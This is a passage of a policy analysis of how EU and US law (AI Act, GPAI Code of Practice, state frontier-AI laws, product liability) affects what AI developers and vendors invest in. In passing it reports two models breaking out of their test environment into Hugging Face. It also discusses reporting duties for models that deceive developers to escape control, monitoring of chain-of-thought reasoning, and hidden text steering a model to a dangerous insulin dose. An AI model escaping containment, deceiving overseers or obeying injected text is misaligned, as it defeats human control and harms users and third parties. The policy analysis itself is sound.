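A draft European standard on logging, CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, describes traceability under the Act as the ability to reconstruct from the logs how a system was functioning, in enough detail to verify that it matched the version on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. Logging the CV, the score, the settings and the model's version number would provide much of that detail, and the definition does not require a record of why the model gave a score of 72.

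The vendor depends on the developer for the version number. If the developer replaces the model without changing its name, the vendor's test results no longer apply to the product it sells. An unplanned change that affects compliance may also count as a "substantial modification", which requires a new assessment. The vendor therefore has a legal reason to pay for *version pinning*, a developer's commitment to keep a named model version available and unchanged for a time. This demand is specific and easy to check, but the developer can meet it by keeping old weights on its servers, without training any model differently.

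### What a rejected applicant can ask for

The employer must tell applicants that it uses the tool and must have competent, trained people with real authority oversee it. If the employer has reason to think the tool endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights, it must stop using the tool and alert the vendor and the authorities.

Article 86 also gives some rejected applicants a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" from the employer. The decision must have a legal or similarly significant effect, and the applicant must believe it harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. For example, the employer might explain that software ranked 2,000 CVs against five criteria, that a recruiter read the top 100, and that the applicant's CV ranked 640th because it did not mention a required licence.

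That reply is honest only if the tool scored the licence. If the model gave only an overall score, the employer does not know why the applicant came 640th. The employer could ask the model, but Reed and colleagues warn that a fluent answer may not be true. Article 86 therefore gives employers a reason to prefer tools that score each criterion separately, but much less reason to pay for a model whose internal workings someone can inspect.

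A court might decide that an explanation is meaningful only if it matches what happened inside the model, which would make interpretability more valuable. But the incentive to bring such a case is weak. The Act sets no EU-wide maximum fine for breaching Article 86, so national law determines the penalty for an employer that refuses an explanation. It is also unclear when the right takes effect, because the 2026 amendment postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk but did not change the date for Article 86.

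### What the developer owes the vendor

These duties reach frontier developers mainly through Article 25. The amended text, on the European Commission's *Article 25* page, requires the vendor and its suppliers to sign a written agreement specifying the information, capabilities, technical access and other help the vendor needs to comply fully. The 2024 version covered suppliers of AI systems, tools, services, components and processes. The amendment adds suppliers of an "AI model", so a frontier developer can hardly argue that it falls outside the rule. Suppliers of free, open-source components are exempt unless the component is a general-purpose model.

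The vendor could use this rule to ask for test results in different languages, advance notice of updates, and permission to attack the model in tests, all of which would make the model easier to audit. The vendor probably could not insist on a model that passes the tests, because the rule covers only help with compliance, judged by the current state of the art. If nobody can yet reliably explain a frontier model's output from its weights, the developer does not owe the vendor such an explanation.

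If the employer instead tells a general-purpose chatbot to rank the CVs, without using the vendor, it gives the chatbot a high-risk purpose. The employer then becomes the provider and takes on all the duties the vendor would have had. The chatbot's maker must cooperate, and the amendment specifies that this includes, where relevant, technical documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing and validation.

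The chatbot's maker can avoid these obligations by having "clearly specified" that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. A sentence in the terms of service might be enough, and a cautious developer has good reason to include one. The rule on written agreements has no such exception, so a developer that knowingly supplies the CV vendor cannot avoid it this way. It can still refuse to supply companies that make hiring tools. If some developers refuse and others sign, vendors will favour those that sign and may pay them more. They would be paying for documents and access, which a developer can provide for a model it has already trained.

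### Who pays the fines

The maximum fine for most breaches of the high-risk duties is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum is the lower of the two. The amendment extends this lower limit to "small mid-caps", which Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) describes as companies with fewer than 750 employees and limited turnover or assets. Giving the authorities incorrect information can lead to a fine of up to €7.5 million or 1% of turnover.

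Using invented turnovers for illustration, the maximum fine would be €600,000 for a small vendor with a turnover of €20 million, €60 million for an employer with €2 billion, and €1.2 billion for a frontier developer with €40 billion. The developer's figure matters because the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amending law, added breaches of the supplier's duties in Article 25 to the conduct that can lead to a fine of this size, a change that has received little attention. The company that trained the model now risks the largest fine, but for withholding documents or access rather than for the model scoring applicants badly.

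National authorities would supervise the vendor in this example. If the developer sold its own CV tool built on its own model, the Commission's AI Office would normally supervise the developer instead. In that case, according to *EU AI Act penalties enforcement*, the developer could also face periodic penalties of up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day a breach continued.

### The unfinished standards

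The Act leaves words such as "appropriate" and "sufficiently" open, and harmonised standards are supposed to make them specific. Two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, write these technical documents at the European Commission's request. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission then reviews each standard and, if it accurately reflects the law, submits a reference to it for publication in the EU's Official Journal. Once the reference is published, a company that follows the standard is presumed to comply with the duties the standard covers. Companies may comply in other ways, but they then have to show that they comply themselves.

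The standards are late. According to a timeline published by the Council of the EU, they were originally due in April 2025 and later in August 2026, when the high-risk duties were due to start. In October 2025 the standards bodies decided to let drafts skip the final vote if the consultation on them went well. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls this "exceptional and temporary" and leaves comments from the consultation for the next version of the standard.

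Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg, lists the quality management standard as ready by July 2026 and those on risk management, logging, transparency, human oversight, cybersecurity, bias and data sets as still in development. The quality management standard gained legal effect on 14 October 2026, about three months after its adoption (Digital Policy Alert, *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*). CEN sent the logging standard out for consultation in May 2026, with publication planned for 30 May 2027. If the Commission's review also took three months, vendors would have about three months before the duties begin.

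The order in which the standards arrive affects what companies buy first. The first standard to take effect covers quality management systems, which consist mainly of written policies and procedures for matters such as testing, data handling and incident reports, so it requires compliance work. The logging draft requires product features but lets each provider decide how much traceability its system needs. The standards on bias and cybersecurity could do more to increase demand for better models, if they include tests that only some models pass. Until those standards exist, a vendor cannot tell a developer exactly what result it needs.

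### What compliance costs

When the Commission proposed the Act in 2021, it estimated that compliance would cost about €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system worth €170,000, or around 4% of its value. Verification might add €3,000 to €7,500, and the organisation using the system might spend another €5,000 to €8,000 a year on human oversight.

The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the proposal, argued in 2021 that a company with a turnover of €10 million could instead pay up to €400,000, largely because it would have to set up a quality management system. Researchers at CEPS, a Brussels institute that had worked on the study behind the official figures, replied that the critics had applied the costs too widely and that the highest figures fit only companies with none of the required practices in place. Both sides may be right about different companies, since an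 established software vendor probably does much of the testing and paperwork already, while a start-up may not.

The official estimate also predates the rules on general-purpose models, so it is a poor guide to what a vendor would spend to get documents and access from a frontier developer. In the 2026 amendment, the European Parliament and Council conceded that delays to standards and national authorities had made the burden "heavier than expected", but gave no new figure. Even the critics' €400,000 would pay for a few specialists for a year but not for training a frontier model, so many vendors would need to ask for the same change to training.

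### Two readings of the delay

The amendment came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the high-risk duties were due to start. It delayed the duties for stand-alone systems, such as the CV tool, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For systems inside products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices, it delayed them from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

The official explanation is that companies could not reasonably comply without standards, guidance or national authorities. The record of missed deadlines supports this, and Orrick also names the standards as a cause of the delay. Other parts of the amendment do not look like a retreat either, since it made the supplier's duties more detailed and attached fines to them. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) notes that legislators also chose fixed dates over the Commission's plan to tie the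 start of the duties to the readiness of the standards. Late standards can therefore no longer postpone the duties without a new law. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) warns companies against treating the delay as a broad pause, since the duties on general-purpose models and most transparency rules kept their original dates.

Companies could still conclude that it is better to wait. A vendor that spent €100,000 preparing for August 2026 gained no legal advantage over a competitor that spent nothing, and it may have to redo some of the work when the standards appear. The same excuse could be used in 2027 if the standards on bias or cybersecurity are late again.

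The amendment also gives vendors a reason to sell early. A vendor that lawfully puts its tool on the market before 2 December 2027 is exempt from the high-risk duties until it significantly changes the tool's design, and it can keep selling copies of the same type and model. Tools intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. Replacing the frontier model might count as a significant design change, so a vendor could pay for version pinning to stay exempt and miss any improvements in robustness that newer models bring.

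The official explanation probably accounts better for why legislators acted, but the sceptical reading may better predict what vendors do next. Even a vendor that intends to comply has good reason to wait for the standards before it negotiates with a developer. If several of the missing standards gain legal effect by autumn 2027, and vendors start asking developers for specific test results, the delay will have helped to create demand. Another postponement would encourage vendors to keep waiting.

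## What the law asks of frontier developers directly

Some rules apply to frontier developers directly because they trained the model. These rules apply even while a CV vendor waits for technical standards before asking the developer for anything. They have applied under the EU AI Act since August 2025 and in California since January 2026, and similar rules will apply in New York and Illinois from 1 January 2027. Most require developers to publish, report or document something. The AI Act also requires them to reduce the risks their models pose, but lets them decide how.

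### General-purpose models under the AI Act

Article 53 of the EU AI Act creates compliance work for providers of every general-purpose model. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* lists technical documentation, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training content. Hogan Lovells' *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024) also lists documentation for companies that build on the model.

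Article 55 adds duties for developers of models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must test the model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses. It must also assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model with adequate cybersecurity (activeMind.legal, *Article 55*).

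The duty to mitigate comes closest to requiring a property of the model. If a model could help someone make a biological weapon, the developer must reduce that risk. The developer could change the training by removing dangerous papers from the data, or change the product layer by adding a filter that blocks dangerous requests. Article 55 allows either if it reduces the risk enough.

### The Code of Practice

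The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed it that summer. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Meta must still obey Article 55 and show its compliance another way.

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) notes that a developer can rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance, but signing it does not bring the legal presumption that comes with a harmonised standard. However, the Commission must take commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine.

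The safety chapter, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces in *Safety & Security Chapter*, applies only to models with systemic risk. Its chairs assumed when drafting it that it would cover 5 to 15 companies. Signatories must examine four risks in every such model: help with weapons of mass destruction, large-scale cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The Code defines loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, which is close to a definition of poor controllability.

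A signatory may release a model only if it judges these risks acceptable under criteria it writes itself. It defines measurable levels of risk, explains which it will accept, and leaves a safety margin for errors in its tests. *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) argues that the Code gives too little guidance on turning such requirements into a working risk management system.

If the risk is too high, the signatory can choose from a list of example mitigations. Some change the model, such as cleaning the training data or training the model to refuse certain requests, while others leave it unchanged, such as filtering inputs and outputs or giving access only to vetted users. The measures must withstand attempts to defeat them, which may favour training the model where filters are easy to evade.

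The Code sets a higher standard for evaluations than for mitigations. Evaluations must be "at least state-of-the-art", which the Code defines as going beyond best practice, while mitigations need only be "appropriate", which best practice can satisfy. If one developer invents a better evaluation, the others may therefore have to adopt it. They have no such clear obligation to adopt a better training method, so the Code will probably create steadier demand for evaluation than for changes to training.

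### Commitment 8 and the developer's budget

Measure 8.1 of Commitment 8 requires a signatory to say who oversees, manages, monitors and independently checks systemic risk. Under Measure 8.2, its board and executives must oversee the allocation of staff, money, information and computing power to these people. Measure 8.3 requires a healthy risk culture, one sign of which is that staff feel able to raise concerns.

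Measure 8.2 is the clearest test of whether a rule can change how a developer divides its budget, because it names computing power, which research and product teams also want. Suppose a developer spends €20 billion a year on computing and gives 1% of it to risk management. If the Commission decided that 3% was appropriate, the developer would have to shift another €400 million a year to risk management.

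But the Code sets no minimum. The resources must be "appropriate for the systemic risks", and nobody has established what share of a developer's resources that implies. The people responsible for managing risk can include the head of research or the head of product, who already control large budgets, so a developer could count much of its computing power as a resource for risk management. A regulator reading the Code for its purpose, however, would probably count only what the developer spent on reducing risk.

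Even a real transfer of computing power to a risk team might not change how the developer trains models, because the team could use it to test finished models or investigate incidents. Training would change only if the team used the computing power to develop safer training methods, or if its findings persuaded others to do so.

In October 2026 the European Commission published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a study of how to interpret the Code's Commitment 8. According to its abstract, the legal analysis compares the Code with practice in other safety-critical industries. It concentrates on Measure 8.1, which covers responsibilities, where it finds that "the need for clarification is greatest", and treats resources in less depth. It recommends priorities for all three measures but provides a detailed checklist only for assigning responsibilities, so developers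 get less guidance on matters such as how much computing power to allocate.

The Commission could itself develop a benchmark for evaluation resources. Before releasing a model, signatories must send the AI Office a report describing the resources available to their evaluation teams. Because there are so few developers to compare, officials could ask why one gave its testers a tenth of what a competitor did. Such comparisons would put more pressure on developers to fund evaluation than the word "appropriate" does alone.

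### The Commission's powers since August 2026

The Commission could not enforce any of these duties for the first year. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to demand information, evaluate models, order corrective measures and impose fines (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

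The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the same maximum fine as for breaches of most high-risk duties, which for a large developer is 3% of worldwide annual turnover. The Commission can fine a developer for breaking the rules intentionally or negligently, withholding information, refusing access to a model or ignoring an order to correct a problem. Most of these grounds concern cooperation with the regulator, which a developer can provide without changing its model.

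The Commission can also take a model off the market. On 11 September its spokesman Thomas Regnier, asked about incidents involving OpenAI's agents, said that "in extreme cases" it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen (2026) notes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had not previously raised a recall publicly over specific incidents. For a developer with €40 billion in turnover, a fifth of it from the EU, losing all EU sales for two months would cost slightly more than the maximum fine. If the developer could restore access only by fixing the model, it would have a strong reason to retrain it, though adding a filter might be enough to restore access.

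The credibility of the threat depends partly on staffing. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission's model evaluation unit had 36 people days before the powers took effect. The chairs of the Code's safety chapter had wanted 100 in the AI safety unit. In July, two OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face from outside their test environment. Brando Benifei, who had steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU learned of it from a company blog post. A small team can still regulate a handful of companies, but this one will depend heavily on what developers tell it.

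### Three American state laws

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 share most of their content. They cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and place their main duties on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. These developers must publish a "frontier AI framework" explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, follow it, and report serious safety incidents. When they release a model, they must also publish a summary of its risk assessments.

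| Law | Main dates | Deadline for reporting incidents | Independent audit | Duty to reduce the model's risks | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Duties from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 | 2 to 15 days under the Code | None, but the Code gives outside evaluators access | Yes, by any suitable means | €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher |
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | 15 days | None | Only as the developer's framework promises | $1 million |
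| New York RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | 72 hours | None | Only as the framework promises | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois SB 315 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 2028 | 72 hours | Every year | Only as the framework promises | $1 million, then $3 million |

New York nearly went further. The version that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Falcon Rappaport & Berkman's *New York’s RAISE Act Is Now Law* says that this version also required developers to publish their test procedures in enough detail for others to repeat the tests. Both requirements would have created more demand for safer or more auditable models than a duty to publish a framework does.

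Hochul objected that the bill would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Legislators then replaced much of the bill with California's approach. The amended text contains no ban on unsafe releases (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the amendment also cut the maximum fines, from $10 million to $1 million and from $30 million to $3 million. Hochul's objection resembles Amodei's objection to mandatory interpretability checks.

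The state fines are tiny beside a frontier developer's revenue. A company with revenue of $40 billion a year takes in $1 million in about 13 minutes, but needs 11 days to take in the EU's maximum fine of 3% of annual revenue. Even a one-in-a-thousand chance of that maximum would cost the company more, on average, than a guaranteed first fine in New York. The state laws also give victims no new right to sue. Bad publicity might matter more to the developer than the fines, and a state's finding that the developer had broken its own safety framework could help plaintiffs in an ordinary negligence suit.

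The state laws hold developers to frameworks they write themselves, so a promise about a model can become enforceable. If a developer promises in its framework to release only models whose reasoning its staff can monitor, releasing one they cannot monitor breaks the law. But this also gives a cautious lawyer a reason to delete the promise or replace it with a commitment to "consider" monitorability.

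The reporting duties create some demand for monitoring. In New York and Illinois, a developer must report when a model deceives it to escape the developer's controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and materially increases catastrophic risk. But the 72-hour deadline for reporting starts only once the developer knows enough to believe that an incident has occurred. A developer with poor monitoring may never know that much, and so may never have to report. This creates the same disincentive to investigate that Ramakrishnan finds in liability law.

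### What auditors will check

Illinois is the only one of the three states to require independent audits. From 2028, a large developer must hire an auditor each year, and the auditor must have experience employing or contracting experts in frontier model safety. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's payment may not depend on the result. The developer must publish a redacted version of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it.

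Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) suggests that the law may mark a shift from disclosure to outside verification, which could make auditable models more valuable. Suppose two developers each promise that their model does not try to evade monitoring. One model reasons in readable text, so an auditor can compare a sample of its reasoning with its actions. The other does most of its reasoning internally, so the auditor can examine only its behaviour, needs more tests and reaches a less certain conclusion. The first developer should get a cheaper audit and a more convincing report.

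The EU Code supports this argument more strongly than the Illinois law does. Signatories must give independent evaluators free access to their most capable models, to the versions with the fewest safeguards, and to any written reasoning the models produce (the "chain of thought"). The Code treats a lack of explainability as a possible source of risk, and it lists a less readable chain of thought as an example of what developers should report to the AI Office. After a serious incident, signatories must investigate which factors contributed to the model's output.

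The safety margin could give developers a financial reason to make models easier to inspect. A signatory has to allow for uncertainty in its risk assessments, so a model that is hard to inspect should need a larger margin, and might need extra safeguards or a later release. If a delay cost the developer €500 million a month, easier inspection would be worth paying for. This incentive depends on the AI Office questioning margins that are too small, since developers choose their own. The access rule also has a gap, because it covers chains of thought only "if available", so a developer whose model writes down no reasoning has none to share.

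The text of the Illinois law supports a narrower view of audits. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires the auditor to say whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the duties on frameworks and disclosure, describe any material deviations, and assess internal controls, including whether senior staff have enough authority. It does not require the auditor to test a model. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) likewise describes an audit of compliance and internal controls. An auditor could probably meet these requirements by reviewing documents and interviewing staff, and a developer could prepare by keeping better records.

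A stricter auditor could argue that confirming a safety claim requires running the model, since the developer must provide all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit. That argument is strongest when the framework contains a specific promise about the model. New York requires the framework to describe "in detail" how the developer handles each subject, while Illinois requires it to describe only how the developer "approaches" them. A developer that publishes one framework for both states would therefore have to give its Illinois auditor the more detailed version.

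The procedural view fits the Illinois text better, at least for the first audits. Auditors have little reason to demand model access that the law does not clearly grant them, especially from a client that decides whether to hire them again. But each report must describe the audit's methods and the kinds of information the auditor reviewed. From 2028, outsiders will be able to see whether any auditor tested a model, unless developers heavily redact those passages.

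## What product-liability law asks of software makers

A developer that meets its duties on safety frameworks and audits can still face product liability, which lets people injured by a defective product claim compensation from its maker. In the EU this liability is strict, and from 9 December 2026 it will expressly cover software. American courts have often treated software as a service, which falls outside product liability, and their tests for a defective design vary by state.

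### The new European directive

*Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, replaces a 1985 law and covers products that first go on sale or into use in the EU after 8 December 2026. The recitals, in *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), explain that software counts as a product even if it runs in the cloud, and that the provider of an AI system counts as a manufacturer.

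Suppose a company sells a phone app that tells people with diabetes how much insulin to take. The app sends blood-sugar readings to a frontier model, which recommends a dose. A user who needs 2 units takes 20 and needs hospital treatment that costs €80,000. The user must prove the damage, the defect and the link between them, but doesn't have to prove carelessness. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect, and a warning that the app makes mistakes doesn't stop it from being defective.

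The frontier developer may be liable too. The maker of a defective component is liable alongside the maker of the finished product, and the definition of "component" is probably broad enough to include a model behind an API. The patient would then have a direct claim against the developer, which a borrower refused by a bank usually lacks, and could claim the whole sum from either company. Contracts may decide how the companies divide that sum between them, but they cannot reduce the patient's claim. The developer is not liable if it proves that the fault lay in the app's design, for example because the app sent the readings in the wrong unit.

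A maker also can't reduce its liability by blaming a third party who exploited the defect. If hidden text in a recipe causes the model to recommend a dangerous dose, the app maker and the model's developer may both have to pay damages. This gives them a reason to invest in robustness, though a filter may be cheaper than retraining the model.

### Liability for updates

A maker can normally avoid liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the product went on sale. The directive removes this defence when the defect is due to software, an update or a missing safety update within the maker's control. Being able to supply updates counts as control, so a developer that runs a model on its own servers stays responsible for as long as it offers the model.

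This makes version pinning riskier for developers. If a developer discovers that an old version recommends dangerous doses and fixes only the new one, a patient could argue that the old version lacked a necessary safety update. The developer could withdraw the old version or add a filter without changing its weights.

A large enough update makes a product legally new and restarts the ten-year period in which people can usually claim. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) warns that an update may also bring an older product under the new rules.

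### Evidence and presumptions

The directive helps injured people obtain and use evidence. In the insulin case, a claim would go through these steps:

1. The patient presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible, such as hospital records and a screenshot of the dose.
2. The court orders the app maker to disclose relevant evidence that it holds, within limits that protect trade secrets. The court can require the company to compile its records into a form that a judge can follow.
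3. If the company does not comply, the court presumes that the app was defective. It presumes the same if the app broke a mandatory safety rule or obviously malfunctioned.
4. If the patient still faces "excessive difficulties" because the technology is complex, the patient need only show that a defect, or its link to the injury, is likely. The court then presumes it.

The company can rebut any of these presumptions. For the last step, the European Parliament and Council give the example of a claimant who would otherwise have to explain the inner workings of an AI system.

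The penalty for failing to disclose evidence gives companies only a limited incentive to keep logs. It applies to evidence "at the defendant's disposal", so a company that never kept logs can argue that it has nothing to disclose. Under the recitals, a product that lacks legally required logging counts as breaking a safety rule, but the AI Act's logging duty won't apply to AI in medical devices until August 2028.

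Logs are more useful for rebutting a presumption. Suppose 100 patients claim €80,000 each, and the app gave 40 of them a wrong dose. With complete logs, the company pays those 40 patients €3.2 million in total. Without logs, it pays €6.4 million if 80 patients win and €1.6 million if 20 do. Leaving aside the cost of keeping them, logs save the company money only if courts would otherwise hold it liable more often than its app was at fault. The directive's presumptions make this more likely, especially for a company with a reliable app.

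Explanations are less useful to the company. If the log shows that the app recommended 20 units, the patient can probably win without knowing why. An explainable model might help the company in close cases, because an expert could test the patient's claim and the court would have less reason to relax the standard of proof. But the explanation might also reveal the defect, so the company's incentive to provide one is mixed, as it is for any investigation of its own product.

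Advice to companies emphasizes compliance work. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) lists five priorities: mapping exposure, preparing for disclosure, reviewing contracts, auditing updates and security, and checking insurance. The contracts should give a company access to information it may need to defend a claim. An app maker, for example, could request this access from a frontier developer. None of the five priorities involves choosing or training a different model, though a law firm can be expected to recommend legal work.

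### Harms outside the directive

The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property or data, except property used exclusively for work and any data used for work. Financial loss, discrimination and breaches of privacy do not trigger liability by themselves. The refused borrower and the rejected job applicant in the earlier examples would therefore have no claim under it, nor would someone whose AI agent wasted their savings. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that JPMorgan Chase warned in October that customers who give an agent their login details will bear any losses.

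The recitals also exclude information, such as the contents of an e-book. Under the old law, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2021 that a newspaper was not a defective product even though it had told readers to leave horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes. If a chatbot gave the same advice, its maker would cite that case. The injured user would reply that the chatbot is software and is unsafe if it generates dangerous advice. The user's argument seems stronger to the extent that the system produces advice for a particular user, but no court has yet applied the new directive.

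### The state-of-the-art defence

A maker can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. The standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible to anyone, regardless of what the company knew. If a university publishes an interpretability method that would have revealed the defect, a developer that never tried it could lose the defence.

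The recitals apply this test throughout the period when the maker controls the product. The maker of a model released in 2027 might therefore have the defence at first, because the flaw was undiscoverable, and lose it in 2028 when someone invents a better way to inspect the model. This may be the directive's clearest incentive for makers to keep up with interpretability research. It also gives a maker a reason to keep its own inspection methods secret, because publishing them could weaken its defence.

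Countries can depart from this defence. Reed Smith reports that Finland will continue to exclude it, while Germany keeps it except for genetically engineered products.

### Late national laws

Each EU country must write the directive into its own law by 9 December 2026. With less than four months left, Reed Smith counted three countries that had finished, twelve with draft laws, seven at an early stage and five with no known progress. Germany's parliament passed its law on 8 October. Austria had no government bill before parliament on 4 December (Januschewsky, 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*).

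Delay matters because an injured person generally can't enforce a directive directly against a private company. In a country that misses the deadline for adopting the directive, the patient would have to rely on the old national law, although courts must interpret it in line with the directive as far as they can. Even where the new law is in place, Wolf Theiss expects in its *EU Product Liability Directive Tracker 2026* (2026) that court decisions clarifying it will take some time.

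### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, to cover some of the remaining gaps. It would have helped people bring claims based on fault, including claims for discrimination or financial loss where national law allowed them. It would also have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems, so a rejected job applicant might have obtained the logs of the tool that screened their CV. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of its drive to simplify EU law.

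*Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the European Parliament split in October 2026 over whether to revive the withdrawn AI liability rules. Alex Agius Saliba, a Socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake". Kim van Sparrentak, a Green, compared harmful AI to an exploding phone charger and asked for liability that covers testing and development. Arba Kokalari, from the centre-right, replied that the AI Act already provides a full rulebook.

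The Product Liability Directive will treat a dangerous AI system much like a dangerous charger, so Van Sparrentak's comparison understates what it already does. Her proposal on testing addresses a gap, because the directive gives developers a defence if they have not yet put a model on the market or into use. The directive also doesn't let companies claim for their own losses, so Hugging Face could not have used it after OpenAI's models broke into its systems. Liability for tests would fall directly on developers and give them a stronger reason to invest in controllability and secure test environments.

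Support for new rules crosses party lines to some extent. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute lists the centre-right MEP Axel Voss among those who see gaps in the law, but the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, maintains that the AI Act is enough.

### Two American tests for a defective design

American courts mostly use two tests for a *design defect*, a flaw in the design of a whole product line. Under the consumer-expectations test, associated with the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Second) of Torts* (1965), a product is defective if it is more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect. The insulin app easily fails this test, because nobody expects ten times the right dose. The test works less well when consumers have no clear expectations, such as about how a chatbot will behave after months of conversation.

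The other test, from the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998), requires the injured person to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk, and that omitting it made the product unreasonably dangerous. California allows claims under either consumer expectations or a comparison of risks and benefits. Its supreme court ruled in *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978) that the maker must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks once the claimant shows that the design caused the injury.

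A plaintiff can prove an alternative design much more easily if a rival's product already uses it. Suppose a competing insulin app blocks any dose more than twice the user's usual one. The block costs $100,000 a year and prevents $360,000 of harm. The patient's expert can show the jury that the block works, what it costs and that customers still use the app. An expert who argues that the frontier developer should have trained its model differently must predict the cost and effects of a model that may not exist. Courts don't generally require a prototype, but even a small experiment could cost more than the claim is worth.

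The test therefore encourages companies to copy proven precautions more than to invent new ones. Filters, age checks and dose limits are easy to see in a rival's product, while developers can keep training methods secret. A training change could still become the standard if one developer published it with good evidence of its cost and effects.

A company can be liable for omitting a precaution even if all its competitors omit it too. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a negligence case, a federal appeals court held tugboat owners liable for failing to carry working radios, although only one line of tugs supplied them. If even one competitor takes a precaution, that may be enough to make the others liable for omitting it.

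### When a later fix becomes evidence

After an injury, a company may want to fix its product but worry that the fix will look like an admission. Courts handle this differently.

| Court | Type of claim | Can a later fix help prove the claim? |
|---|---|---|
| US federal | Negligence or defective product | No |
| California state | Negligence | No |
| California state | Strict product liability | Yes |
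| EU national | Product Liability Directive | An update alone doesn't prove a defect, but a court can consider recalls and other safety measures |

Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence allows exceptions. For example, if the app maker claims that a dose limit was impossible, the patient can use the limit it added later to show that one was feasible. The rule covers only measures taken after the claimant's injury. If a developer fixed its newest model on Monday and an older version hurt someone on Tuesday, the rule doesn't exclude evidence of the fix. Courts generally don't apply the rule to other companies' fixes either, so a claimant can still cite a rival's improvement as an alternative design.

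California's more permissive rule comes from *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974), in which the maker of an off-road vehicle had switched the gearbox from aluminium to stronger iron after an accident. The state's supreme court reasoned that a mass producer wouldn't leave a defect in place just to keep evidence from one jury, because the defect would lead to many more lawsuits. That reasoning also applies to a chatbot with millions of users, but its maker might still hide a safety fix inside a general upgrade, which would make its changes harder to audit.

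The choice of court can therefore matter. Federal courts usually apply Rule 407 even to claims under California law, but *Raine v. OpenAI*, the suit over a teenager's suicide, began in a California state court.

### Whether American law treats software as a product

These tests help an injured person only if product liability applies. Haykel writes in *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (2025) that American jurisdictions typically treat standalone software as a service rather than a product, though courts may be starting to distinguish a company's own software design from content that its users post. In 2025, for example, a federal judge in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* let product claims over a chatbot's design proceed. Product liability applies more easily to software inside a physical product. In August 2025, a jury for the first time found Tesla partly liable for a crash involving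 its Autopilot system.

Two federal bills from 2025 would change developers' liability in opposite ways. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced, would define AI systems as products and let injured people sue developers under federal law for defective design or inadequate warnings. It would also restrict contract terms that unreasonably limit a developer's liability. If the bill passed, a bank or app maker would have a better chance of passing its losses on to the frontier developer.

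Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act would instead protect developers from some lawsuits when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use their models. To qualify, a developer would have to publish and update documents on how the model works, its limitations and the instructions that shape its behaviour. A developer could meet most of these conditions without retraining its model. Any bill that Congress does not pass before its current term ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse.

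## Lawsuits against chatbot makers and the changes that followed

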